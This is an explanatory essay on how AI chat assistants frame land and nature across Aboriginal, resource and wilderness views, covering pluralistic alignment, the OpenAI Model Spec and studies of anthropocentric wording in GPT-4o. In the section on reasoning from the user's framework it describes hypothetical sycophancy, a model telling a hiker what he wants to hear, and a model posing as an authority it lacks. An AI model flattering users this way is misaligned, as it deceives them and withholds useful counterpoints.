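# How Language Models Handle Culturally Different Relationships to Land and Nature

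## Three ways of relating to land

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that produce text. People ask these assistants whether a river should have a dam, how to look after a forest, or what a mine would do to a town. A good answer needs facts about fish, floods and wages, but it also depends on some idea of what land is, and people disagree about that. Some regard land as kin, to whom they owe duties. Others hold the resource view, that land is mainly for people to use, with care, for livelihoods, materials and income. Still others hold the wilderness ideal, that nature is most valuable where people have not altered it. These categories are rough, and many farmers, hunters and park rangers hold parts of all three views.

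### Country

Peoples in many parts of the world regard land as kin. In Aboriginal English, Country means a people's land, waters, sky, beings and ancestors taken together, to which they belong and owe care. In *Nourishing Terrains*, written for the Australian Heritage Commission, the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose (1996) observed that people use the word much as they would a person's name. They sing to country, worry about it and long for it, and they say it hears and takes notice in return. Rose wrote as an outsider with long experience. She worked on nearly twenty Aboriginal land claims, according to Australian Book Review's *Dreaming Ecology*, a review of another of her books.

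Aboriginal writers describe the same relationship from their own experience. In *When the Country breathes*, an article for the Aboriginal-owned newspaper Koori Mail, Todd Jigarru Condie (2026) calls Country family, archive, law ground, classroom and provider. On this account, a single tree may be shade, medicine, ancestor and responsibility together, so a permit system that counts trees as units of timber or habitat leaves out most of what a tree is. Anne Poelina, a Nyikina Warrwa professor, told the Environmental Defenders Office (2024) that Country is a living ancestor and an active listener.

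This kind of belonging involves work. April Bright, one of the Aboriginal people whom Rose quotes, said, "If you don't look after country, country won't look after you." Looking after country includes burning grassland in the right season, harvesting selectively, and leaving some places alone. According to a settler's daughter who remembered the practice, people at the Ganmain and Deepwater swamps in New South Wales could hunt or fish part of the wetland each year, but never the same part two seasons in a row.

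Mary Graham (2008), in *Some Thoughts about the Philosophical Underpinnings of Aboriginal Worldviews*, names two basic precepts: the land is the law, and you are not alone in the world. Ambelin Kwaymullina (2005), in *Seeing the Light*, explains the first through creation. The Ancestors came into a featureless world, gave shape to land, water, sky and life, and gave living things the Law, the way of living that keeps the world going. Their tracks and stopping places remain sources of that Law, so a rule belongs to a spring or a hill, and the people of that place learn it there. In a later essay, Graham (2023) adds that Aboriginal Law is less a code for human conduct than an account of how people and land fit together, with balance as its chief concern. The Law also has practical effects. Rose reports that sites along the red kangaroo's ancestral track in Central Australia coincide with the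 animals' favoured habitat, and that protecting the sites gives the kangaroos refuges in drought.

If law and knowledge belong to places, not everyone may speak about every place. People need specific authority to paint, sing or tell the stories of someone else's country, and hearing a story does not give a person the right to repeat it. Age and gender restrict some knowledge further. The rule for strangers is "always ask", a phrase Rose takes from the anthropologist Fred Myers, and the owners may refuse. The rule applies to Aboriginal people too. Bright described finding turtles dead in the ground after people from elsewhere, whom she took to be Aboriginal, had burned the cane grass without consulting her people. Poelina follows the rule in her interview. Although she was born in Broome and calls it home, she begins by acknowledging that this Country belongs to the Jugun and Yawuru people.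 Any statement of "the Aboriginal view" of a river is therefore hard to justify, because authority over that river belongs to a particular, named group.

### The resource view

The resource view starts from the fact that everyone depends on land somewhere. A mine, a plantation or a fishery may be the only large employer in a district, and its royalties and taxes can fund schools and hospitals far away. Houses, phones and wind turbines all need timber or metal. Someone who opposes every mine but still uses copper moves the damage to places they don't see, without reducing it.

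Poorer countries can also argue from fairness. Countries that are now rich cleared their forests and burned their coal first. Asking others to leave theirs untouched means asking people with less money to pay for a benefit that everyone shares. The United Nations General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development includes peoples' sovereignty over their natural wealth.

Use can also be a form of care. A family that means to fish the same lagoon in thirty years has a reason to leave enough fish, and people who work the land learn things that visitors do not. William Cronon, an environmental historian who opposes careless extraction, accepts much of this in *The Trouble with Wilderness; or, Getting Back to the Wrong Nature* (1995). He writes that the dream of a landscape nobody works belongs to city people whose food comes from a supermarket, and that treating all use as abuse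 leaves no room for responsible use. He judges use by whether people can keep using a piece of nature without diminishing it.

The argument from care holds only if users expect to be there when the damage arrives and have enough control of the land to keep others from stripping it. A company with a short lease may meet neither condition, and the people who receive the revenue do not always live beside the tailings dam. In *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment*, Unai Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) name unsustainable use as an important driver of the decline in biodiversity, and trace it to decisions that give priority to what markets trade. Their report comes from IPBES, the UN-backed body through which governments assess research on biodiversity. This finding is stronger evidence against unlimited extraction than against the careful form of the resource view.

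### The wilderness ideal

For most of the history of English, "wilderness" meant wasteland. Cronon shows that as late as the eighteenth century people described it with words such as "desolate" and "barren" and expected to feel terror there. Two movements reversed this meaning. Romantic writers, drawing on the theory of the sublime, taught readers to look for God on mountaintops and in chasms and waterfalls. In the United States, the myth of the frontier held that the nation had formed its character on wild land, so when the frontier closed in the 1890s, people had a reason to save what remained. Yosemite had already become a park in 1864 and Yellowstone in 1872. Taste influenced which places were chosen. The early national parks were mountains and canyons, no swamp became one until the 1940s, and the grasslands still had none when Cronon wrote. In the Wilderness Act of 1964, Congress defined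 wilderness as a place where "man himself is a visitor who does not remain".

People had lived there for a very long time, and Cronon's main criticism of the wilderness ideal is that it leaves them out. The movement for parks came soon after the last wars against Native Americans. The government moved the people who lived on these lands onto reservations, and tourists could then imagine that they were seeing untouched creation. The Blackfeet ceded land that is now in Glacier National Park on condition that they could keep hunting there, but officials later treated their hunting as poaching. Cronon sees the same pattern abroad when campaigners in rich countries set out to protect a rainforest from the people who live in it.

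Rose makes a similar case for Australia, where settlers who saw no fences concluded that nobody owned the land. In 1986 she was travelling through cattle country in the Northern Territory with Daly Pulkara, an Aboriginal man from the district, and stopped to film some spectacular erosion. She asked him what he called this country, and he said it was "the wild". He was using the word for damaged land, whereas in English it usually means land that people have left alone. The opposite of the wild was quiet country, where a person who knew how to look could see generations of care.

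Defenders of wilderness can make their case without claiming that the land was ever empty. The novelist Wallace Stegner, whom Cronon quotes, argued that human beings are the most dangerous species on the planet and also the only one that can choose to leave something alone. Protecting wilderness puts that choice into practice. It matters most for animals that cannot survive beside roads and farms, and the history of Romantic poetry does not change what a wolf or an old-growth owl needs. Cronon concedes that large tracts of wild land deserve protection, and he considers the independence of nonhuman nature an indispensable check on human arrogance.

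The reply answers the charge that wilderness is only a fantasy, but it doesn't settle who decides on the restraint and who has to live with it. On that question, the evidence supports the critics. Pascual and colleagues find that policies giving local people authority over protected areas often make conservation last longer and improve lives.

### The IPBES typology

Disputes between these views often stall because each side uses the word "value" for something different. IPBES proposed a common vocabulary, which governments approved in 2022. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability*, a shorter account published in *Nature* in 2023, divides the subject into four layers. The deepest layer is world-views and knowledge systems. The second is broad values, which are general principles such as justice or stewardship. The third is specific values, which are judgements about why a particular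 piece of nature matters. The top layer is the indicators people use to measure them, such as tonnes of fish.

The three kinds of specific values are instrumental (nature as a means to human ends), intrinsic (nature for its own sake), and relational (the relationships and duties people have with nature). The paper also describes four ways of relating to nature that apply across the layers, and illustrates them with a river and its estuary.

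| Way of relating | What it stresses | What fish might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Living from nature | Instrumental value | Food, or a catch to sell |
| Living in nature | Mainly relational value | Part of a fishing community's sense of place |
| Living with nature | Intrinsic and relational value | Fellow inhabitants with a right to exist |
| Living as nature | Kinship, oneness, interdependence | Members of one's clan |

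The resource view fits best under instrumental value and living from nature. It fits less well where using the land or water is also a way of life. At Chilika Lagoon in India, traditional fishers sold their catch and also saw being fishers as part of who they were. Decision-makers had focused only on extraction or on strict conservation. Restoration succeeded after they considered both, along with the fishers' ties to the wetland, and in 2001 the lagoon came off the international list of wetlands in trouble.

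The wilderness ideal corresponds to intrinsic value and, less closely, to living with nature. "Living with" suggests neighbours, whereas in the wilderness ideal people only visit. Much of what its admirers seek, such as solitude, awe or a test of strength, has instrumental or relational value for people, even when campaigners speak of nature for its own sake.

Country comes closest to relational value and living as nature, but it also fits the other categories in the table, since it feeds people, houses them and contains other beings with claims of their own. A deeper difficulty is that the typology sorts values that people hold, whereas in Rose's account the ultimate values of country are not for humans to settle, because they came with creation. A spring, for example, can be a source of law as well as something people value. Pascual and colleagues acknowledge that their typology may not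 capture every value in every knowledge system. It is still a useful translation for policy, provided nobody mistakes it for what Aboriginal people themselves would say.

It also lets researchers count how often each way of valuing nature appears in studies. The *Nature* paper reports on a random sample of 1,163 studies that put a value on nature, published between 2010 and 2020. Instrumental values made up 74% of the specific values in them. The shares were 41% for living from nature, 34% for living with nature, 20% for living in nature and 5% for living as nature. Only 2% of the applications concerned Indigenous territories.

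### The Whanganui River

The Whanganui runs from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Tongariro Power Scheme diverts water from the Whanganui's headwaters and two other rivers into Lake Taupō and the Waikato River to generate electricity. In 2001 the regional council renewed the permits of the scheme's operator, Genesis, and Māori groups appealed. The Environment Court's *Ngati Rangi Trust v Manawatu Wanganui Regional Council* (2004) states that the diversions are "culturally unacceptable to Maori".

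*New Zealand court case*, an entry in the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's database of environmental law, summarizes the judges' reasoning. They found that the worst harm was to the wairua, or spirit, of the people, for whom taking part of the river takes away part of the iwi (the tribe). They weighed this harm against the scheme's contribution to the national electricity supply, and let the diversion continue but cut the permits from 35 years to ten. Genesis appealed, and in 2006 the High Court reversed the decision on the length of the permits.

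Someone who sees the river chiefly as a resource has good reason to prefer 35 years, because a power company needs time to recover its investment and households need the electricity. Someone who sees it as an ancestor has reason to end the diversion, or at least to reopen the question soon. A defender of wilderness might also oppose the diversion, to keep the river's flow natural, but would disagree with the iwi about what a healthy river looks like. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* lists the removal of traditional structures from the river as a grievance, along with the loss of its headwaters, but wanting an unmarked river is no reason to regret the removal of those structures.

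The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* recognises the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements, and makes it a legal person. The Act lists a saying of the iwi, "I am the River and the River is me", among the river's intrinsic values. Two people, who together hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, speak for the river. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain other laws must take its status into account and state in writing how they have done so.

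Under section 16, the Act does not affect existing private property rights or anyone's rights to the water unless it expressly provides otherwise. The river came to own the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned, but personhood by itself did not return the headwaters to it.

In *The limits of legal personhood*, Hemopereki Hoani Simon (2026) argues that the state praises Māori ideas in the settlement but keeps the power to decide, and that a river which can act only through state-approved human representatives is still subject to human authority. The text of the Act supports much of this argument, especially on water. The Act does allow officials to treat the river's status as the determining factor in a decision, and the judges of 2004 had no such statute to rely on. But it leaves officials to decide whether to do so against a large economic interest, which is close to what Simon objects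 to.

### Differences within peoples

Many Indigenous people take part in industry, though the Whanganui case could suggest that the two are opposed. In Alaska, the Red Dog zinc mine operates on land owned by NANA, a corporation whose shareholders are Iñupiat. In Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, the Gumatj clan of the Yolngu people owns a company that mines bauxite. Galarrwuy Yunupingu, whom Rose quotes as calling the land his backbone, is a leader of that clan.

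This need not be a contradiction. In a 1994 document for planners, another Yolngu clan said they were kin to the sea and asked for the right to say yes or no to exploration and mining on their land and sea country. A clan with that right may refuse one mine and accept another, and its members may disagree.

The idea that Indigenous people are natural conservationists is a flattering stereotype. Cronon observes that admirers of wilderness idealise "primitive" peoples but stop admiring them when they do something modern. Rose reviews the long argument over whether Aboriginal people were conservationists. One side cites the extinction of giant mammals, and the other cites species that vanished after Aboriginal land management stopped. She thinks the question is badly framed because "conservationist" describes people responding to a crisis that Aboriginal management had not produced. Today, conservation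 agencies often want to kill feral animals to save native ones, but interviews in Central Australia found that favouring some species over others does not fit easily with how many Aboriginal people there see the world.

### How a model could acquire a default

Developers usually train a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which teaches it facts and habits of phrasing. People, or other models following written guidelines, then judge its answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Either stage could give the model a default framing, the view of land its answers assume when the user has stated none. If the training text resembles the valuation studies, it will reflect living from nature far more often than living as nature. Romantic nature writing is also plentiful in English, while much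 knowledge of Country never reaches print. Judges may then reward the framing that sounds neutral to them. The two stages could also favor different framings, so finding a particular model's default requires testing it.

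## What an assistant can do when users' frameworks differ

A developer who finds a default framing in a model still has to decide what the model should do when a user sees land differently. The options are easiest to compare on a single case. The case below and its answers are invented.

### A lithium mine beside a river

A company wants to dig an open-pit mine beside a river in northern Australia to supply lithium for batteries. To keep the pit dry, it would pump out groundwater that feeds the river and a nearby spring through the dry season. Three people ask an assistant what to consider in deciding whether the mine should go ahead. One is a Traditional Owner, a member of an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander group with inherited rights in a place and duties to it. She says that the spring is family and that she has to answer for it. Another works at an older mine that will soon close,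 and says the district has to make its living from the ground. The third hikes the river gorge every winter and loves it because nobody has built there.

Suppose the model's default framing is the resource view, and it keeps that framing whatever the user has said. All three users then read that the mine would bring jobs, royalties and battery metal, and that decision-makers should weigh these against water use, harm to wildlife and effects on cultural heritage. They also read that good engineering and consultation with stakeholders can limit the damage. This answer treats the Traditional Owner's spring as "cultural heritage", one of the harms to limit, and treats her as a stakeholder, like the hiker.

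The model could instead give every user the range of views. Some people judge a mine by the income it brings and by whether the water will last for other uses. Others want the gorge left alone because few such places remain. For the people whose Country it is, the spring may be kin that they have a duty to look after. The model would set out what each view implies for the mine and let the user weigh them.

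Or it could reason within each user's framework and give three different answers. The Traditional Owner's answer would cover what the pumping could do to the spring, who else shares responsibility for it, and what she can ask the company to disclose. The worker's would cover how long the jobs would last, whether the company would hire locally, and what the aquifer could support after the pit closed. The hiker's would cover how much of the gorge would stay free of roads and noise, and whether the river could recover.

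### The three pluralisms

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) introduced the terms researchers use for alternatives to a single default. Alignment means making AI systems act on human intentions and values. Sorensen and colleagues argue that the usual training method assumes a model should fit the average human preference, and so treats disagreement as noise.

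Under Overton pluralism, one answer sets out the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if people can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic response includes every one of them. The survey of views about the mine is an attempt at this.

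A model with steerable pluralism can answer faithfully from within a stated framework when asked. The framework may be a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group, and the answer has to be consistent with it or follow from it. The three tailored answers about the mine are meant to do this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the field, adds that changing the output is not enough. For example, adding the word "Country" to the same list of costs and benefits would change the answer the Traditional Owner gets without making it faithful to their framework.

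Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as members of a given population would. If 55% of the district's residents would approve the mine, 25% would approve it with a limit on pumping and 20% would refuse it, then asking the model a hundred times should produce roughly that split. Such a model is useful for testing a survey before sending it to real people, but it is a poor adviser because chance would decide which of the three users heard the case for refusal.

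Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a model that matches proportions repeats the majority's view most often, even when that view is harmful, and that somebody has to choose the population. At the river, the population could be all Australians, the district, the people downstream or the clan, and each would give different proportions. A good match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer the same option. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall figure of 50% right. If the groups were mine workers and Traditional Owners, the model would match the district's overall figure while misreporting both groups.

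### Keeping a default

A fixed default has practical advantages. Everyone gets the same answer, so users can discuss it with one another and critics have a definite answer to assess. The model does not have to guess at anyone's beliefs. Many people who ask a short question also want a short answer, which has to leave out most views.

A default can pass as neutral. In the sketch, both sides of "jobs against the environment" treat the spring as something for outsiders to price or protect, but the framing looks balanced because it has two sides. The worker, who shares most of the default, will probably notice no slant, while the Traditional Owner will notice it at once and have to use her next message to correct it. A popular model gives the same slant to everyone who asks, so it misleads more people than a slanted human adviser with a few clients.

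A defender of defaults can reply that every answer has some framing, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that even pluralism may never be completely neutral. On this view, it is fair to ask only that the model disclose its framing, which it could do by saying in one sentence that it has treated the river mainly as a resource and that some people would start elsewhere. Disclosure would deal with the false neutrality, but the same users would still have to ask for an exception every time. Sorensen and colleagues object more strongly to models so fixed on one perspective that nobody can steer them to another. That objection doesn't apply to a default that users can change on request, but a developer who allows such changes has already accepted some steerable pluralism.

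### Setting out the range of views

Each user can learn something from an answer that surveys the different views. The worker may never have heard why the spring matters, and the hiker may not have thought about what happens to the town when the old mine closes. Sorensen and colleagues expect such answers to encourage deliberation. They contrast them with the confident, opinionated advice that models often give, which earlier research found to affect users' judgements.

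The Traditional Owner still has reason to object. She said she has a duty to the spring, and the model replied that some people see it that way. This reduces a duty that binds her whether she likes it or not to one opinion among several, equal to the hiker's preference for empty gorges.

Better wording answers part of this objection. If the families responsible for the spring believe they must protect it and are not free to trade that duty away, the model can report this. A worker who rejects the duty can still accept that as an accurate description. But the survey also presents the duty as something for the reader to weigh against wages and scenery, which she believes nobody may do. The model cannot remove this difficulty without taking her side against the worker. Legislation sometimes narrows the gap. For example, an answer about the Whanganui River can present part of the iwi's claim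 as law.

Someone also has to decide which views belong in the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the answers, and then polling people on which are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. In a national survey, a clan of a few hundred people would fall below almost any minimum. A minimum low enough to include the clan would also let in poorly supported claims, which could create false balance by giving weak positions the same standing as strong ones. The paper's suggested remedy is to state how much support each view has. That works badly here, because the national popularity of a clan's view of its own spring is close to irrelevant.

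Wu and Bodhwani offer a more suitable test. Their window holds viewpoints that people have voiced or validated, even uncommon ones. The reference set, the list of viewpoints researchers score an answer against, could then come from people who live with the river. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) point out in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* that the window shifts as norms change, so any such list needs revision. Judging by Cronon's history of the word "wilderness", for example, a survey of English readers in 1750 would probably have missed the wilderness ideal.

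### Reasoning from the user's framework

Steering avoids the Traditional Owner's objection because the model starts from the duty she described. But it risks sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answers towards the user's apparent beliefs. If the hiker says he loves the empty gorge, the model might reply that empty gorges are precious and the mine would be a mistake, which teaches him nothing.

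An assistant can reason from a user's framework without agreeing with the user, because a framework can have consequences its holder dislikes. If the worker cares about lasting livelihoods, a mine that runs for twelve years and leaves too little water for cattle does badly by his own standard. The hiker's ideal may count against the car park at his end of the gorge. The Traditional Owner's law may require her to consult another family before she speaks about the spring. A faithful answer would include such points when they apply. A model that never mentions the unwelcome consequences of users' own premises is probably flattering them, though only experiments can show how often that happens.

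The model can also go wrong by inferring the framework from the user's identity. If the woman had said only that she was a Traditional Owner, a model that assumed she opposed the mine would be stereotyping her. The Gumatj clan, for example, owns a mining company. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad attributes can hide the differences among people who share them. They also note that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while members of a population may still disagree about it. Wu and Bodhwani similarly accept labels such as nationality for defining and checking a reference population, but not as a guide to what its members think. So a model should rely on what the user has said about the river, and ask if she has not said enough.

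Some frameworks also depend on an authority that a model does not have. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how well models follow organisations' ways of making decisions, defines faithfulness as genuinely adopting a policy rather than just mimicking its outputs. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed widely in how closely they followed the organisation's process, so a reader could not have told from the outputs which values a model was applying.

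Much of the law of a spring cannot be written down and handed over like an organisation's policy, because only people with authority for the place may tell it. A model has no such authority, so if it announced what the law required, however fluently, it would be imitating someone who does. An assistant that presented itself as an Elder would be doing this explicitly.

The model can give much useful help without such standing, just as a solicitor can prepare a church's case without being a priest. It can take the duty as the Traditional Owner has described it, work out how the pumping would affect it, and draft questions for the company. It should work from her premises and leave the people who hold the law to fill any gaps in it.

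*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, the fitting of a model to one user's values, as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the two, because accurately predicting what one user prefers does not show that a system represents disagreement in a wider population. The mine example supports this distinction, because all three users could be pleased with their answers and still arrive at the public meeting without knowing why the others object, even though they must all live with the same decision about the river. A model could answer from the user's framework first, then briefly say who would see the matter differently and why. This combines steerable with Overton pluralism and adds a paragraph to the answer.

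### Fact, value and authority

People who ask about the mine may have any of several questions in mind, and a balanced answer is appropriate for only some of them.

| Question | Kind | What a good answer gives |
|---|---|---|
| Will the aquifer fall? | Fact | The best evidence and its uncertainty |
| Would a weaker spring be too high a price? | Value | The range of views, or reasoning from the user's own |
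| Does the law let the Traditional Owners refuse? | Authority, as a legal fact | What the law provides |
| Who ought to have the final say? | Authority, as a question of value | The competing claims and the reasons for them |
| Who may speak for the spring? | Authority within a people | A referral to the people concerned |

Hydrologists can investigate the aquifer with test wells and computer models. If the evidence points to a fall of two metres, an assistant that adds "some residents expect no change" misinforms everyone. If the forecast is very uncertain, the answer should give a range of estimates rather than a range of opinions. Steering would do as much harm as false balance here, because the worker and the Traditional Owner need the same figure.

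Local people may have some of the best evidence. A family that has watched the spring for generations may know how it behaved in past droughts. A model that treats everything the Traditional Owner says as a statement of values would ignore that evidence.

How much a weaker spring matters is a question of value that a test well can't settle. An assistant can reasonably respond by describing a range of views or by reasoning from the user's own framework.

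Questions of authority need more care, because people use the same words to ask different questions. A lawyer can look up whether the law gives the Traditional Owners a veto, a right to negotiate or only a chance to comment. If the model told the user that opinions differ on this, she would know less about her own rights than she should. People do disagree about who ought to decide. An elected government, the residents of the district and the Traditional Owners can each make a serious claim, so the model should again survey the different views. The Traditional Owners themselves decide who may speak for the spring. A model that picked a spokesperson would be claiming authority over them, and one that listed rival claimants could make a local dispute worse. It should instead explain that the group decides and help the user find its representative body.

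Sorting questions into facts and values is not neutral either. If the Law comes from places, as Kwaymullina holds, then it is hard to separate what a place is from what people owe it. A hydrologist cannot check the statement "the spring is my ancestor", but the person who makes it is not reporting a preference. Calling the statement a value understates it, while calling it a fact commits the model to a cosmology that the hiker may reject. The distinction is still useful for deciding when to offer balance, but a model can reason from the Traditional Owner's framework without pressing her to adopt the distinction.

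### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

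Under the Spec, the model should approach contested questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a particular perspective, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It should not infer such a request from what it thinks a user wants to hear. This rule guards against the flattery that the hiker received, but how it applies to the Traditional Owner is less clear. She told the model how she sees the spring but did not ask it to reason from that view, so a strict reading gives her the survey. The update also adds a subsection on context, which covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. That points towards an answer on her terms. The second reading seems better because the duty she described is part of her question.

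OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own idea of the good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to leave value judgements to users, but whoever writes or trains the default still has to decide what an objective account of a spring contains.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. In the mine example, it could tell the worker about the state of the aquifer in twelve years and leave the conclusion to him.

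The guidance on cultural difference is general. Newsroom America reports a new default about following relevant social norms, and defines care partly as attending to the circumstances of those affected. The Aboriginal rule "always ask" could well count as a relevant norm at the spring. But miners and hikers have norms too, and the Traditional Owner counts the river among those affected. None of the five values explicitly mentions land, nature or Indigenous peoples, so a model has to infer what they imply for the mine.

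Steerable pluralism most benefits whoever controls the product. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version before the reorganisation, ranks instructions from developers (the businesses and others who build products on the model) above instructions from users. Mowshowitz found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the update. An Aboriginal corporation could therefore build an assistant that starts from Country. The mining company could also build one for its information office that starts from the resource view, and if the Traditional Owner asked that assistant for another framing, the company's instructions could override her request.

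OpenAI limits how far it adapts models to a place in its own consumer products. The red-line principles in its 2025 Model Spec allow localisation to override only the weakest defaults, except for legal compliance, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines have not changed. Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults, so ChatGPT should not adopt a local view of land, whether the clan's or the mining town's, merely because the user is in northern Australia.

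These are aims, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A dispute like the one over the mine, where a duty, a wage and a love of empty places all matter, would make a harder example. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, so communities with views on such cases can propose some.

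Anthropic has a document, which it calls a constitution, that sets out how its model Claude should act. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the contrast. The difference could matter to the Traditional Owner. A model with good judgement might address her duty to the spring without an explicit request, because a considerate listener would. But without a rule to point to, she would find it harder to predict when the model would do this, and harder to show that it had gone wrong if it didn't.

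## How chatbots word their answers about nature

Researchers can look for a model's default framing by asking it a plain question about a river or a tree and studying the wording of its answer. They draw on ecolinguistics, the study of how language affects people's treatment of the living world. They look for anthropocentric framing, which presents other living things and places by their use or meaning to humans. "Livestock", for example, names an animal by what a farmer does with it. They contrast this with ecocentric wording, which treats ecosystems and everything in them as valuable in their own right.

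The contrast between anthropocentric and ecocentric wording only partly matches the three views of land. Anthropocentric wording overlaps with the resource view and ecocentric wording with the wilderness ideal, but a river that is also an ancestor does not clearly fit either. The studies can still show whether a model describes land by its uses without being asked.

### Counting words in GPT-4o's answers

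Grasso, Locci and Di Caro (2025), in *Towards Addressing Anthropocentric Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, with prompts about animals in general, specific animals (dogs, pigs, horses, chickens, cows, wolves and fishes), trees, soil, mountains, rivers, the sea and climate change. Some prompts were questions, such as "What are mountains for?" Others asked for a description or gave the model a sentence to complete, such as "rivers are..."

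Each prompt had three versions. The neutral version set no viewpoint, while the anthropocentric and ecocentric versions told the model to adopt the named viewpoint and keep strictly to it. For climate change, the versions asked about harm in general, harm to humans and harm to non-human entities. The researchers ran each of the 48 resulting prompts ten times, varying the amount of randomness in the model's word choice, and collected 480 answers.

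They then used software to extract the noun phrases from the answers and rank them by frequency. Guided by earlier work in ecolinguistics, they went through the list by hand and picked out the terms they judged anthropocentric. The resulting glossary has 424 entries, including "meat", "fur", "dairy products", "skiing" and "leisure". They removed very common words such as "the" and "of" from the answers and measured what share of the remaining words matched the glossary. The share was 37.14% in the neutral answers (4,749 of 12,784 words), 45.22% in the anthropocentric answers (5,856 of 12,950) and 29.70% in the ecocentric answers (4,819 of 16,221).

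The counts alone don't establish Grasso and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o has a strong anthropocentric bias. The share for neutral answers was almost exactly halfway between the shares for deliberately human-centred and deliberately nature-centred answers. The study also has no human-written text for comparison. If encyclopedia entries on cows and rivers also scored 37%, the finding could still matter, but it would be more about how people usually write in English than about GPT-4o.

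The glossary is also a problem because the researchers drew it from the same answers they later scored. The shares are surprisingly high, too. Words like "fur" and "skiing" could hardly make up 30% of the words in an answer that keeps strictly to an ecocentric viewpoint, so the list probably also includes far more ordinary words.

The choice of prompts also matters. "What are mountains for?" presupposes that mountains have a purpose, and the easiest purposes to name are human ones. Five of the seven specific animals in the prompts are domesticated. Grasso and colleagues read the frequent use of the verbs "domesticate" and "serve" in the neutral answers as implicit bias. But a biologist describing a dog would also say that people domesticated it, and "serve" appears in harmless phrases such as "the forest serves as a habitat."

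The answers themselves are more informative about land than the totals are. When asked about trees, the sea and mountains, GPT-4o usually began with ecology and discussed human uses later. It began its answers about rivers with people and what rivers have meant to human civilisation. The researchers did not calculate separate scores for different subjects, so the 37% covers pigs as well as mountains and cannot be used as a score for land.

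### How a phrase about rivers gets its score

One phrase used for rivers in the neutral answers is "source of water for drinking, agriculture, and transportation". The software removes "of", "for" and "and" and reduces the other words to their dictionary forms, which leaves five words: source, water, drinking, agriculture and transportation. If the glossary includes only "agriculture" and "transportation" from this list, two of the five words match and the phrase scores 40%.

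Next, the researchers look at the verbs. The only verb in "Rivers are a source of water" is "are", which is uninformative. If the model had written that rivers "serve" people by supplying water, they would have counted the verb as ecologically negative. Last, they consider the phrase's position. Because it comes early in the answer, they take it as a sign that the model treats rivers primarily as something for people to use.

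That reading is reasonable, but rivers do supply drinking water, and an account of them that left this out would be a poor one. An accurate sentence can still reveal a framing through what the writer puts first and what the writer omits. Counting words doesn't measure order, omissions, or the writer's attitude. "A cow is not a machine for making milk and meat" could score as high as a dairy advertisement, because both mention the products.

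The researchers' reading also involves judgement. They list "ecosystem services" among human-centred expressions but treat "providing oxygen, filtering air pollutants, and offering habitats for various animals" as ecocentric roles for trees. Many economists would call clean air an ecosystem service, so another careful reader could have coded the oxygen and the filtering as human-centred. Neither this study nor its sequel reports having a second person code the same words independently.

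### The same test in German and Italian

Later in 2025, Grasso and Locci, in *A Multilingual Investigation of Anthropocentrism in GPT-4o*, repeated the test in German and Italian and added flowers as a subject. They kept the three versions of each prompt and the ten runs. For each language they made a matching glossary of 424 noun phrases, chosen from the most frequent in the anthropocentric answers. For English they reused the earlier counts.

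| Share of words matching the glossary | Ecocentric prompt | Neutral prompt | Anthropocentric prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.70% | 37.14% | 45.22% |
| German | 14.27% | 21.27% | 35.08% |
| Italian | 26.64% (corrected) | 25.35% | 43.40% |

Grasso and Locci's Italian ecocentric figure of 13.12% should be 26.64%, based on their counts of 3,282 matches in 12,319 words. The printed figure is the share of *distinct* words that matched (149 out of 1,136) and seems to have been put in the wrong column. Their significance test for Italian fits the corrected figure.

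The corrected figures show that GPT-4o's share of human-centred vocabulary rose slightly when it was told in Italian to take an ecocentric view, whereas the printed figures show the share halving. The model may have failed to follow the instruction. It may equally have followed it by criticising farming and industry, which would also use many of the glossary's words.

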